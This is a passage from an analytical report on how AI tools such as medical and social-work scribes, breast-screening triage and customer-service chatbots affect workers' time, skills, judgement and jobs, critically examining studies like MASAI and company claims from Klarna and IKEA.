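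More recent surveys report larger savings. European Central Bank research, covered in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), found that 52 per cent of workers in 11 euro-area countries used AI at work in 2026, double the share in 2024. Users reported saving a median of three hours a week. These are workers' own estimates, which may be too high, as the doctors' seem to have been, and may leave out some of the time spent checking AI's output. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes a survey in which AI users said they saved roughly 11 hours a week but spent more than six checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already allow for that work, the real saving is under five hours.

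In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked their Danish surveys to official employment records and found that AI had essentially no effect on earnings or recorded hours. One reason may be that some people use the time saved to rest during the working day. In a South Korean survey, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), AI use raised the share of working time spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. This seems to conflict with the Danish answers, though workers may be reluctant to tell a survey that they take longer breaks. The Korean paper counts this leisure as a real benefit to workers that productivity statistics miss, but it helps clients only if rested workers treat them better.

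### Attention during the visit

The most direct evidence of better human contact comes from the visit itself, while the scribe takes notes. In the Singapore study, clinicians looked at the patient for 77.1 per cent of the consultation when they used the scribe, compared with 69.6 per cent when they did not. Consultation length did not change significantly. Of 39 patients surveyed, 27 agreed that their doctor had focused on them more.

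The gain in minutes is small. Multiplying the average share of eye contact by the average length of a consultation gives about 8.0 minutes without the scribe and 8.4 with it, a difference of 24 seconds. If consultations really stayed the same length, the difference is about 50 seconds. Tan and colleagues also studied only nine clinicians, all experienced users. The clinicians chose which of two clinic sessions to hold with the scribe and knew that someone was watching. A patient may still notice the extra eye contact if it comes while they describe a symptom.

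The same calculation gives a smaller gain for the London trial than the advertised 23.5 per cent. *More time with the patient. Less time with the keyboard*, a page by the vendor, TORTUS, reports that the median share of an appointment clinicians spent on direct care rose from 70.0 to 86.5 per cent, while the median appointment shrank from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes. Direct care therefore rose from roughly 12.9 to 14.6 minutes, an increase of about 13 per cent. The advertised figure is the growth in the share of the appointment spent on direct care. The trial compared 104 clinicians with their own earlier work and had no separate control group, so other changes over those months could have contributed.

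Even so, 1.7 minutes more per appointment would be a gain for the patient. The appointments also became 1.5 minutes shorter, which frees 18 minutes over a clinic of 12 patients. The clinic could use that time to see a thirteenth patient or spend it with the first 12.

An employer can fill an hour saved at a desk with another case, but can't easily redirect the attention a doctor gives a patient during a visit. That attention may therefore survive budget pressure better than the other promised benefits, as long as appointments don't keep getting shorter.

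### Whether the people served are better off

Few studies have measured whether scribes benefit patients or clients. In a network of emergency departments, 82.0 per cent of patients gave staff the top score for listening when the clinician used a scribe, compared with 76.6 per cent otherwise, according to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*. But patients were not significantly more likely to recommend the department, and staffing or crowding may have affected the scores. UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) registers an analysis of patients' ratings from the UCLA trial, including whether the doctor spent enough time with them. The trial assigned scribes to doctors at random, so the results should be more reliable, but the entry had none when UCLA last updated it in January 2026.

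There is even less evidence in social work. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that councils mostly evaluated scribes by efficiency, counting hours saved, assessments completed or visits per worker. Some also measured staff well-being or the quality of records, and a few better-resourced councils involved people with experience of care. Almost none had systematic evidence on whether decisions became better or fairer, or how clients experienced the change. Councils often bought the tools because they were short of staff and money, which gave them a strong reason to look for savings first. Lara Groves, who co-wrote the report, says in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* that saving time does not necessarily benefit the public.

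An AI scribe can also make contact worse for some people. Social workers told the institute about children who disliked being recorded because it reminded them of police interviews. Others said they would not use the tool with clients who had paranoia or schizophrenia.

Public attitudes to AI note-taking depend heavily on whether a person checks the notes. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes in England in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. In their experiment, which Meers described at the CELCIS webinar, carers randomly received one of three accounts of a social care assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third described the same tool but did not mention a check, and carers rated that assessment much worse on almost every measure.

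With a check, the tool did better than handwritten notes on some measures, including whether the process was transparent and gathered enough information for a fair decision. It did worse on privacy and on whether the process treated the client "as a person, not just a case". The last result casts some doubt on councils' claim that the tool can make care more human, although the carers were responding to a written scenario rather than meeting a social worker who looked at them instead of a laptop.

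Meers and colleagues sort people into enthusiasts, cautious adopters, pragmatists and the resistant. Most carers who left comments were cautious adopters, who would accept the tool if someone checked its output and asked for their consent. Pragmatists disliked it but thought overstretched services had little choice. A minority, many of them older, rejected AI in social care altogether.

### Writing as part of the work

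Some researchers object to treating note-writing as a chore that AI can take over to free up time, because whoever writes a note has to decide what mattered. Durham University describes an article that calls AI scribes "narrative technologies". According to the article, a scribe selects, filters and rewords a conversation, so it works more like another clinician in the room than like a stenographer. On this view, a social worker who signs a scribe's draft has handed over some of the thinking as well as the typing.

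In a small South Korean trial described in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, four social workers who visit older people at home used an experimental AI scribe for two weeks. It picked up information they had missed during interviews. But the recording, and the AI's citations of it, also came to be treated as a kind of authority on what belonged in the record, which helps determine who qualifies for support. A recording can't capture an empty fridge or a child who goes quiet when a parent enters the room, so the record will omit these details unless the social worker mentions them aloud or adds them later.

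Morgan takes the opposite view, and calls the scribe a Dictaphone with a typist built in. Earlier in his career he dictated notes for an administrator to type up, and nobody thought the typist was doing social work. The comparison is fair for a tool that transcribes dictation, because the social worker still chooses the words, but less fair for one that summarises an hour's conversation.

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, some social workers using AI scribes started from the AI's summary, some used only the transcript and wrote their own report, and others dictated their thoughts after the visit. The last two methods probably save less time, but they require the social worker to work out what the visit meant.

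The choice matters most for people who are still learning. In the *JAMA* study, doctors in training (residents) saved 94 minutes of documentation for every eight scheduled hours, about seven times as much as fully qualified doctors. Only 37 residents had a scribe, so the figure is uncertain. Rotenstein and colleagues say that writing notes is critical to residents' learning, and that nobody yet knows how having a scribe write the first draft affects it.

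## Leaving judgement and complex cases to people

The promise that AI will give people more time for complex cases depends on what makes a case complex. The word has at least four senses, which breast screening illustrates:

| Sense | What makes the case hard | Example from breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | People and software have seen few cases like it | Invasive lobular cancer, an uncommon type that can look subtle on a scan |
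| Ambiguous | The evidence supports more than one answer | A shadow that two radiologists interpret differently |
| High in stakes | A mistake does serious harm | Any scan that shows a cancer |
| Conflict of values | People disagree about what matters, even when they agree on the facts | Whether to search harder for early changes that may never become dangerous |

A case can be complex in one sense and simple in the others. The stakes are high with a large, obvious tumour, but any radiologist can spot it. An expense claim may be unusual, but a mistake on it would do little harm. An elderly client who keeps falling but wants to stay at home is a common case with clear facts, yet the social worker still has to weigh the client's safety against their freedom.

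AI does not reliably get worse as cases become more complex. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 76 per cent, doctors without it 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone 92 per cent. Yet a model that hospitals were using for the seemingly more routine job of flagging patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did badly in an independent test. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

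An employer who gives routine work to software and complex work to people may therefore assign both kinds of work wrongly. Greater accuracy doesn't resolve conflicts of values, however. A better forecast of the elderly client's next fall would not settle how much risk the client should be free to take.

### How triage works in breast screening

Triage means sorting cases by risk or difficulty to decide who or what handles each. One of the largest tests of AI triage is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which enrolled about 106,000 women in south-west Sweden in 2021 and 2022. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. MASAI randomly assigned half the women to this double reading and half to a process that used AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen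 reading versus standard double reading*, describe the steps of the AI process:

1. Software called Transpara gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of scans get each score.
2. Scans that score 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and scans that score 10 go to two.
3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the scan. If it scored 8 or more, the radiologist then turns on marks that highlight suspicious spots.
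4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for more tests, or refers the scan to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. For the riskiest 1 per cent of scans, the instruction is to recall the woman unless the software has obviously raised a false alarm.

The score estimates how likely cancer is, not how hard the scan is to read. Some of the highest-scoring scans are probably among the easiest to read, because the tumour is obvious. Radiologists still had to identify the ambiguous scans themselves and refer them to a meeting. They did this for about 4 per cent of women, with or without AI.

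A radiologist read every scan partly because, according to Lång and colleagues, leaving the final decision to a radiologist meets established legal requirements, whereas the law on AI reading scans alone is uncertain. They also credit radiologists with keeping false alarms down. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 2,875 had scans that scored 10. Radiologists recalled 416 of them, and 208 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling everyone with that score would have meant tests for another 2,459 women, although a few of them may have had cancers that the radiologists missed.

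Radiologists also found cancers that triage alone would have missed. Of the 244 cancers that screening detected in these women, 36 were in scans that scored 9 or lower. Only six of the 36 were among the 30,464 scans that scored 7 or lower. At 50 scans an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours on these low-risk scans for each cancer found. A health service could reasonably decide either way on whether that is a good use of a scarce specialist's time, since the answer depends partly on values.

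### What the trial found

The main counts for the whole trial come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
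| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards that screening detected, was 80.5 per cent with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8 per cent without it (262 of 355). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

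Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but the difference was 11 cancers, which could easily be due to chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of uncertainty from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. That is between 0.70 fewer and 0.28 more per 1,000 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The researchers ruled out an increase of more than 20 per cent, as they had set out to do. The result supports the claim that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for most scans, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

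The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If all of those would otherwise have been found within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Many would presumably have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm, in which case treatment only hurts the woman. Finding a dangerous cancer early can save her life, but Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three main analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

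Radiologists made 1.15 readings per woman with AI and 2.07 without it, a cut of 44 per cent. Almost all of the saving came from dropping the second reading of scans that scored 9 or lower. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimate that AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's working time over the first 80,000 women's scans, again assuming 50 scans an hour. At the same rate, the whole trial would have saved about 970 hours, or six months. The real saving may be smaller if second readings of normal scans are quick, or if radiologists look for longer when nobody else will check the scan.

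The trial's planned measurements also did not include what radiologists did with the time saved. Hernström and colleagues write that it could go to "more complex patient-centred tasks". Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the reduced workload "frees up time for complex cases". Neither offers any data on this. A hospital that is short of radiologists could just as well use the hours to shorten a waiting list or cover for an unfilled post.

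### What it costs to keep only the hard cases

MASAI doesn't show what happens when people get only hard cases, because its radiologists still looked mostly at normal scans. Excluding joint meetings, scans that scored 10 made up about 13 per cent of their readings in the AI group. Without triage, the share would have been about 7 per cent. An employer who lets software handle every easy case changes the mix of work much more, which creates new problems.

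The most serious risk is that software will wrongly sort some cases as easy. MASAI's researchers know about the cancers in low-scoring scans because radiologists read those scans, and they could trace later diagnoses through a cancer registry. A council whose software closes "simple" requests for help may never hear from the people it wrongly turned away. Checking a small sample of the closed cases may not reveal these mistakes either. If one closed case in 1,000 was sorted wrongly, someone who checks 500 at random has a 61 per cent chance of finding no errors.

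Rare cases are particularly hard to monitor. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI detected more of most types of invasive cancer but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 without AI). Hernström and colleagues considered whether the software gives these cancers low scores, but an earlier study does not support that explanation. The difference may be due to chance, and even with 106,000 women, the trial was too small to tell.

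Hard cases are also more tiring. Suppose a caseworker spends half of an eight-hour day on 60 easy cases, at four minutes each, and the other half on 16 hard ones, at 15 minutes each. If software takes the easy cases and the employer fills the gap with hard ones, the caseworker handles 32 hard cases a day. That is twice as many difficult decisions, but a manager who counts completed cases will see a drop from 76 to 32. The same can happen to customer-service staff when a chatbot answers all the simple questions. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue and heavy caseloads, so hard cases might need more than 15 minutes each once they fill the whole day.

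Finally, people get less practice. *Ontological deskilling*, an article on how doctors lose expertise, describes a common concern that trainees and practitioners will have fewer chances to repeat a task, get corrected and consolidate what they have learned. Beginners learn what normal looks like from easy cases. MASAI sensibly allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read scans alone, but a health service that adopts the same rule has to give new radiologists that experience somehow. Most of the trial's radiologists read at least 5,000 scans a year. A 44 per cent cut would leave someone who read 5,000 with 2,800, unless the programme screened more women or employed fewer radiologists.

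### Whether experts lose their skills

Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the work that exercised it. The best-known evidence that AI can deskill experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

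*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using software to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after doctors became used to it. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

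Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of ability. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also questions whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

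Osmani also suggests that the doctors may have been busier. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. Perhaps AI made up for only part of the skill they had lost, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the rates with and without AI.

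The study has other weaknesses. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The result held after adjustment for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably differed in other ways too. The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which affects how much they see. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) fairly describes the finding as "a contested first signal".

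By contrast, a longer study found that detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 patients matched for their characteristics. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived even improved. This study was not randomised either, and results from one centre may not apply elsewhere.

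*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal that published the Japanese data, points out that the doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with tiny growths that matter less. If so, the detection rate that both studies rely on is a poor guide to whether AI helps patients.

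Recent experiments outside medicine give stronger evidence of cause and effect, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, could use GPT-5 on the first 12. Everyone did the last three alone, and the people who had used AI performed worse and were less persistent.

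Employers who see only assisted work may overestimate their staff's skills and not notice such a decline. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask AI for help in the middle of the session. Afterwards, those who had asked solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This gap may exist partly because weaker solvers are more likely to ask. But people's scores with AI overestimated how well they later did without it.

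How people use AI makes a difference. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that encouraged people to think about what they were handing over to an AI assistant. People who received it later performed about as well unaided as people who had never had the assistant, so the feedback seems to have prevented a loss of skill. None of these experiments shows what years of AI use would do to an expert, and their results probably apply more to trainees.

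### The argument from accuracy

People often argue that a person should still help judge cases that AI judges as well as an expert, because the two together will be more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

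People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when AI was better.

Two of the tasks they discuss show the pattern. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
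|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. The people judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they presumably couldn't tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested AI alone. The researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so errors by the agents may remain.

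Their new analysis offers some support for dividing the work. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In most of the older experiments, both had made the whole decision and the person had the final say. The finding is a correlation, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show that people should get the complex parts, so an employer would have to find out which parts people do better.

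Other researchers are more optimistic about combining people and AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the 2024 results look poor because researchers have paid too little attention to human learning. People who find out whether each decision was right could gradually learn when to trust the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, even when the AI was weaker than a typical person. They also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone. However, that paper defines "synergy" as improvement over people working alone, so the gain does not show that the combination beats whichever of the two does better alone.

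The medical evidence has the same gap. MASAI showed that a radiologist with AI can match or outperform two radiologists without it, but no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. In the trial of written diagnostic cases, AI alone did better than doctors using it. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to involve people where they are still better at the task, or at some part of it. Because AI keeps improving, accuracy doesn't justify permanently reserving any kind of case for people.

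### The argument from accountability

A second reason to keep a person in charge is that somebody should answer for a decision, explain it and correct it if it is wrong. Sánchez notes that a doctor's judgement belongs to an identifiable, licensed person, whereas responsibility for an AI system's output is spread among the developer, the organisation that deploys the system and the user.

The objection is that signing off on a decision doesn't give a person control over it, as bank employees discovered when they had to defend their software's refusals. Accountability can even discourage independent judgement. In Science Media Centre Spain's article on colonoscopy, Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, suggests that a doctor may find it less risky to agree with AI than to overrule it. The recruiting director who had to explain only disagreements was in a similar position.

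Organisations can also take responsibility without a person deciding every case. Sánchez describes an autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. In a trial with 900 people, it correctly identified 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and 90.7 per cent of those without it, which met targets agreed in advance with the American medicines regulator. No specialist checked its results at the point of care. Patients still need someone to answer for the system's mistakes, but that could be the clinic or the manufacturer, as long as whoever is responsible has the power to correct mistakes and compensate people for them.

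### The argument from legitimacy

People may also want a decision-maker they can question and persuade. This matters most when values conflict. The elderly client who keeps falling can explain to the social worker why staying at home is worth the risk, and the social worker may come to see the choice differently. An accurate forecast that the client will fall again cannot replace that conversation. Brown's statement for the Ministry of Justice similarly treats winning people's trust as part of good public service.

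But human decisions can be unfair too. Two social workers may weigh safety and freedom differently, so the outcome may depend on who is on duty. Software can apply the same weighting to everyone, and the public can debate what that weighting should be. In breast screening, for example, a health service has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each cancer found. That choice affects thousands of women, and a radiologist reading one scan is not in a good position to make it.

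Consistency can also be dangerous, because a biased system would repeat its mistakes on what Tucker calls "a massive scale" if nobody supervised it. The legitimacy argument for human judgement is therefore strongest for setting the rules, hearing appeals and deciding cases that the rules don't fit, and weaker for reading every scan.

Women's willingness to join the MASAI trial is weak evidence of whether they would accept AI alone. Only 172 of 106,106 declined, but those who took part knew or could find out that the trial involved radiologists as well as software.

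### The argument from preserved skill

Even if AI is more accurate today, people may need to keep judging cases so that someone can recognise its mistakes and take over when it fails. This argument relies on Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade, although the evidence from colonoscopy is still limited.

The objection is that this practice can harm patients. Suppose a screening programme the size of MASAI's AI group switched off the software for one woman in ten so that its radiologists could practise without it. At the trial's detection rates, the programme would find seven or eight fewer cancers among those 5,300 women. Some of those cancers might be harmless, but a woman with a dangerous one could fairly ask why she should be put at risk to keep radiologists in practice. Some skills may also not be worth maintaining. For example, few organisations would now employ people to do calculations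 by hand in case their computers broke down.

Staff can practise their own judgement without patients or clients losing the benefit of AI. In the MASAI trial, radiologists read each scan before turning on the software's marks, so they still searched for tumours themselves while the women benefited from the AI. However, the radiologists had already seen the risk score, which may have influenced how hard they looked. An employer could also give staff old cases with known outcomes to judge without AI. This would take up some of the time AI saves, but it would put no patient or client at risk, and it would show whether people could still do the work alone.

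## Three ways to use AI in customer service

Employers in customer service have used similar software in very different ways. Some give support agents an AI system that suggests replies, but the agents still talk to customers. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, let a chatbot answer most customers and employed fewer people. IKEA's main retailer also let a chatbot answer routine questions, but trained call-centre staff to give advice on interior design. Economists have studied AI-suggested replies in detail, but most of the figures about Klarna and IKEA come from the companies themselves.

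### Suggestions for human agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

Over the autumn and winter of 2020–21, the company gave many of these agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies or links to technical documents. Customers never saw the suggestions. Agents could edit or ignore them, and on average used 38 per cent of them.

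With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. They finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once, while average customer satisfaction barely changed. Managers decided who got the assistant first, so the main comparison was not randomised. But training places were limited, so members of the same team started at different times, and the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with similar colleagues who did not. An earlier pilot with about 50 agents, half of them chosen at random, gave similar results.

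The effect varied widely between agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 per cent more problems an hour, and newcomers with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and the quality of their work, measured by problems solved and customer satisfaction, fell slightly.

The assistant's training may explain this pattern. The software company's supplier gave extra weight to conversations by top performers, so the assistant passed some of their methods on to everyone else. The best agents had little to learn from their own methods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may also have distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in the customer service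 operations of the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

This is expertise-levelling. The best agents supplied many of the examples that made other agents more productive, while their own advantage shrank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may need to pay people for contributing to an AI system's training.

Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. During occasional outages lasting minutes or hours, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this gain. The estimates are rough because outages were rare, but they show no sign of the deskilling that some experiments have found when people lose access to AI.

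The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening those chats by 14 per cent. It shortened chats about the most common questions, on payroll and account access, by only about 10 per cent, because agents already knew the answers. For the rarest problems, the reduction was only 11 per cent, perhaps because the assistant had too few examples to learn from.

The job became more pleasant in some ways. Customers wrote more politely, and requests to speak to a manager, which had occurred in about 6 per cent of chats, fell by almost a quarter. Agents with less than six months' experience were also less likely to leave, although the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

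The agents kept control of the conversation throughout, so the assistant fits most definitions of human-centred AI, but that does not guarantee their jobs. The researchers calculate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12 per cent fewer working hours, equivalent to more than one post in an office of ten. They had no data on wages or hiring, so they could not tell how the company responded. Managers thought agents might have earned larger bonuses at first, but said companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them.

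### What happened at Klarna

A more capable chatbot can answer customers without an agent. In February 2024 Klarna, which lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to Fortune (2024), the company said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to improve profits by $40 million that year.

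Klarna was also shrinking its own staff. In December 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the workforce had fallen by 22 per cent to 3,500 since hiring stopped, mostly because Klarna didn't replace people who left. Fortune (2024) reported that he won employees over by promising them part of the gains. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports that average pay rose by nearly 60 per cent between 2022 and 2025.

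News stories often conflate these two figures, which refer to different people. The chatbot mostly replaced agents who worked for outsourcing companies rather than Klarna. Customer Experience Dive reports Siemiatkowski as saying that none of them lost their jobs, because the outsourcing companies moved them to other clients. The outsourcing companies would know better than he does whether this is true.

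The fall in Klarna's own headcount is also weaker evidence about AI than it looks. About a fifth of its employees leave each year. At that rate, a company with 4,500 employees that replaced nobody would have 3,600 after one year and fewer than 2,900 after two, which is close to what happened at Klarna. We can tell from these numbers that Klarna stopped hiring, but not how much of the leavers' work AI took over. Siemiatkowski sometimes starts the count from 7,000 employees, which makes the fall look larger. Klarna had that many in early 2022, but it laid off about a tenth of them that May, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

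In May 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service, and that this had led to "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna then had two freelance agents, in a trial that let people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. A spokesperson said that the company still wasn't replacing other employees who left, and that it was "very much still AI-first".

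Many headlines nevertheless said that Klarna had given up on AI, and the story has lasted. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (November 2026) lists Klarna among the companies whose AI systems fell short of expectations.

Siemiatkowski disputed the story within days. *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports that the chatbot was by then doing the work of 800 agents, up from 700 a year earlier, and still handled two-thirds of chats. It was also answering harder questions, such as why Klarna had refused a customer a service. Klarna wanted people to handle "higher-end" conversations that it had previously outsourced.

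The company has since raised its estimate only slightly. In November 2025 it said the chatbot did the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). In February 2026 it put the figure at about 850 agents, according to the workplace publication Charter. So the chatbot's work kept growing slowly after the supposed retreat.

Nobody independent appears to have checked these figures, but some can be tested against each other. In May 2025 the chatbot was handling 1.3 million enquiries a month, or 1,625 for each of the 800 agents. Klarna said human agents needed 11 minutes per chat, so each agent would have had almost 300 hours of chats a month, about twice a full-time job. The claim is therefore plausible only if each agent would have handled two chats at once, as support agents often do.

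Klarna's comparisons of quality are less convincing. It says that the chatbot resolves chats in two minutes rather than 11 and satisfies customers as well as human agents do. But the chatbot gets many simple questions, such as whether a payment has gone through, while human agents get more of the disputes and complications, so equal satisfaction doesn't show that the chatbot is as good as they are. Gergely Orosz, a software engineer and writer, tried the chatbot in 2024 and called it a "filter". He found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him on to a person.

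Klarna's latest accounts do not suggest a return to a large human workforce either. Klarna (2026) reports spending $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up 14 per cent from $51 million a year earlier. Revenue grew 27 per cent and active customers 8 per cent, so spending per active customer rose by about 5 per cent. That rise could reflect better human support, but the category also covers other operations.

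Klarna corrected a quality problem by adding some human support, but kept automating and reducing its workforce. Siemiatkowski expects the company to shrink from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, according to Fortune (2026).

### What happened at IKEA

Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA shops, described a different outcome to Reuters in June 2023. Its chatbot, Billie, had handled 47 per cent of customers' queries to its call centres over two years. Since 2021 Ingka had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers, who help customers plan rooms by phone or video. Sales through this remote channel were €1.3 billion in the 2022 financial year, about 3 per cent of the total, and Ingka wanted to raise the share to 10 per cent by 2028. When asked whether AI would reduce the number of employees, a manager said Ingka was not seeing that at the time.

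All of these numbers come from Ingka, and they omit the most important outcomes. The 8,500 figure is the number of people trained, not the number who got a new job and kept it. It also doesn't show whether the new work paid better. Design advice probably requires more expertise than answering questions about deliveries, but some call-centre workers may have preferred the old job, and not everyone is good at selling kitchens.

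The €1.3 billion includes sales that Ingka would have made without redeployment, because some customers who bought a kitchen after a video call would have bought one in a shop anyway. Only the additional sales can pay for the advisers. To know how large those were, Ingka would need to compare customers who were offered advice with similar customers who were not.

Even at a successful retailer, the new work may not pay for everyone the chatbot could replace. Suppose an adviser costs €40,000 a year and the retailer keeps 20 cents of each additional euro of sales after paying for the goods and other costs. The adviser then has to bring in €200,000 of additional sales a year to cover the cost. Ingka's remote sales, divided equally among the 8,500 people it trained, come to about €153,000 each, including purchases that would have happened anyway. The cost and margin are invented, and many of those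 people may have advised customers only part of the time or started after the 2022 financial year.

### Finding enough other work

IKEA could consider this option because many of its customers wanted help they weren't getting. Someone furnishing a small flat may gladly spend an hour with a designer, but few people want a longer conversation about whether Klarna received their payment. A company in Klarna's position therefore can't simply reassign its agents to provide more of the same service.

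How much other work an employer needs to find for its staff also depends on how long the automated queries took. Suppose a chatbot takes over 47 per cent of the queries at a call centre with 1,000 agents, and these are simple queries that took half as long as the rest. They made up about 31 per cent of the agents' working time, so the employer needs new work for about 310 people, not 470. A company that expects to redeploy people can do this calculation before it buys the chatbot, and check whether customers would pay for that much other work.

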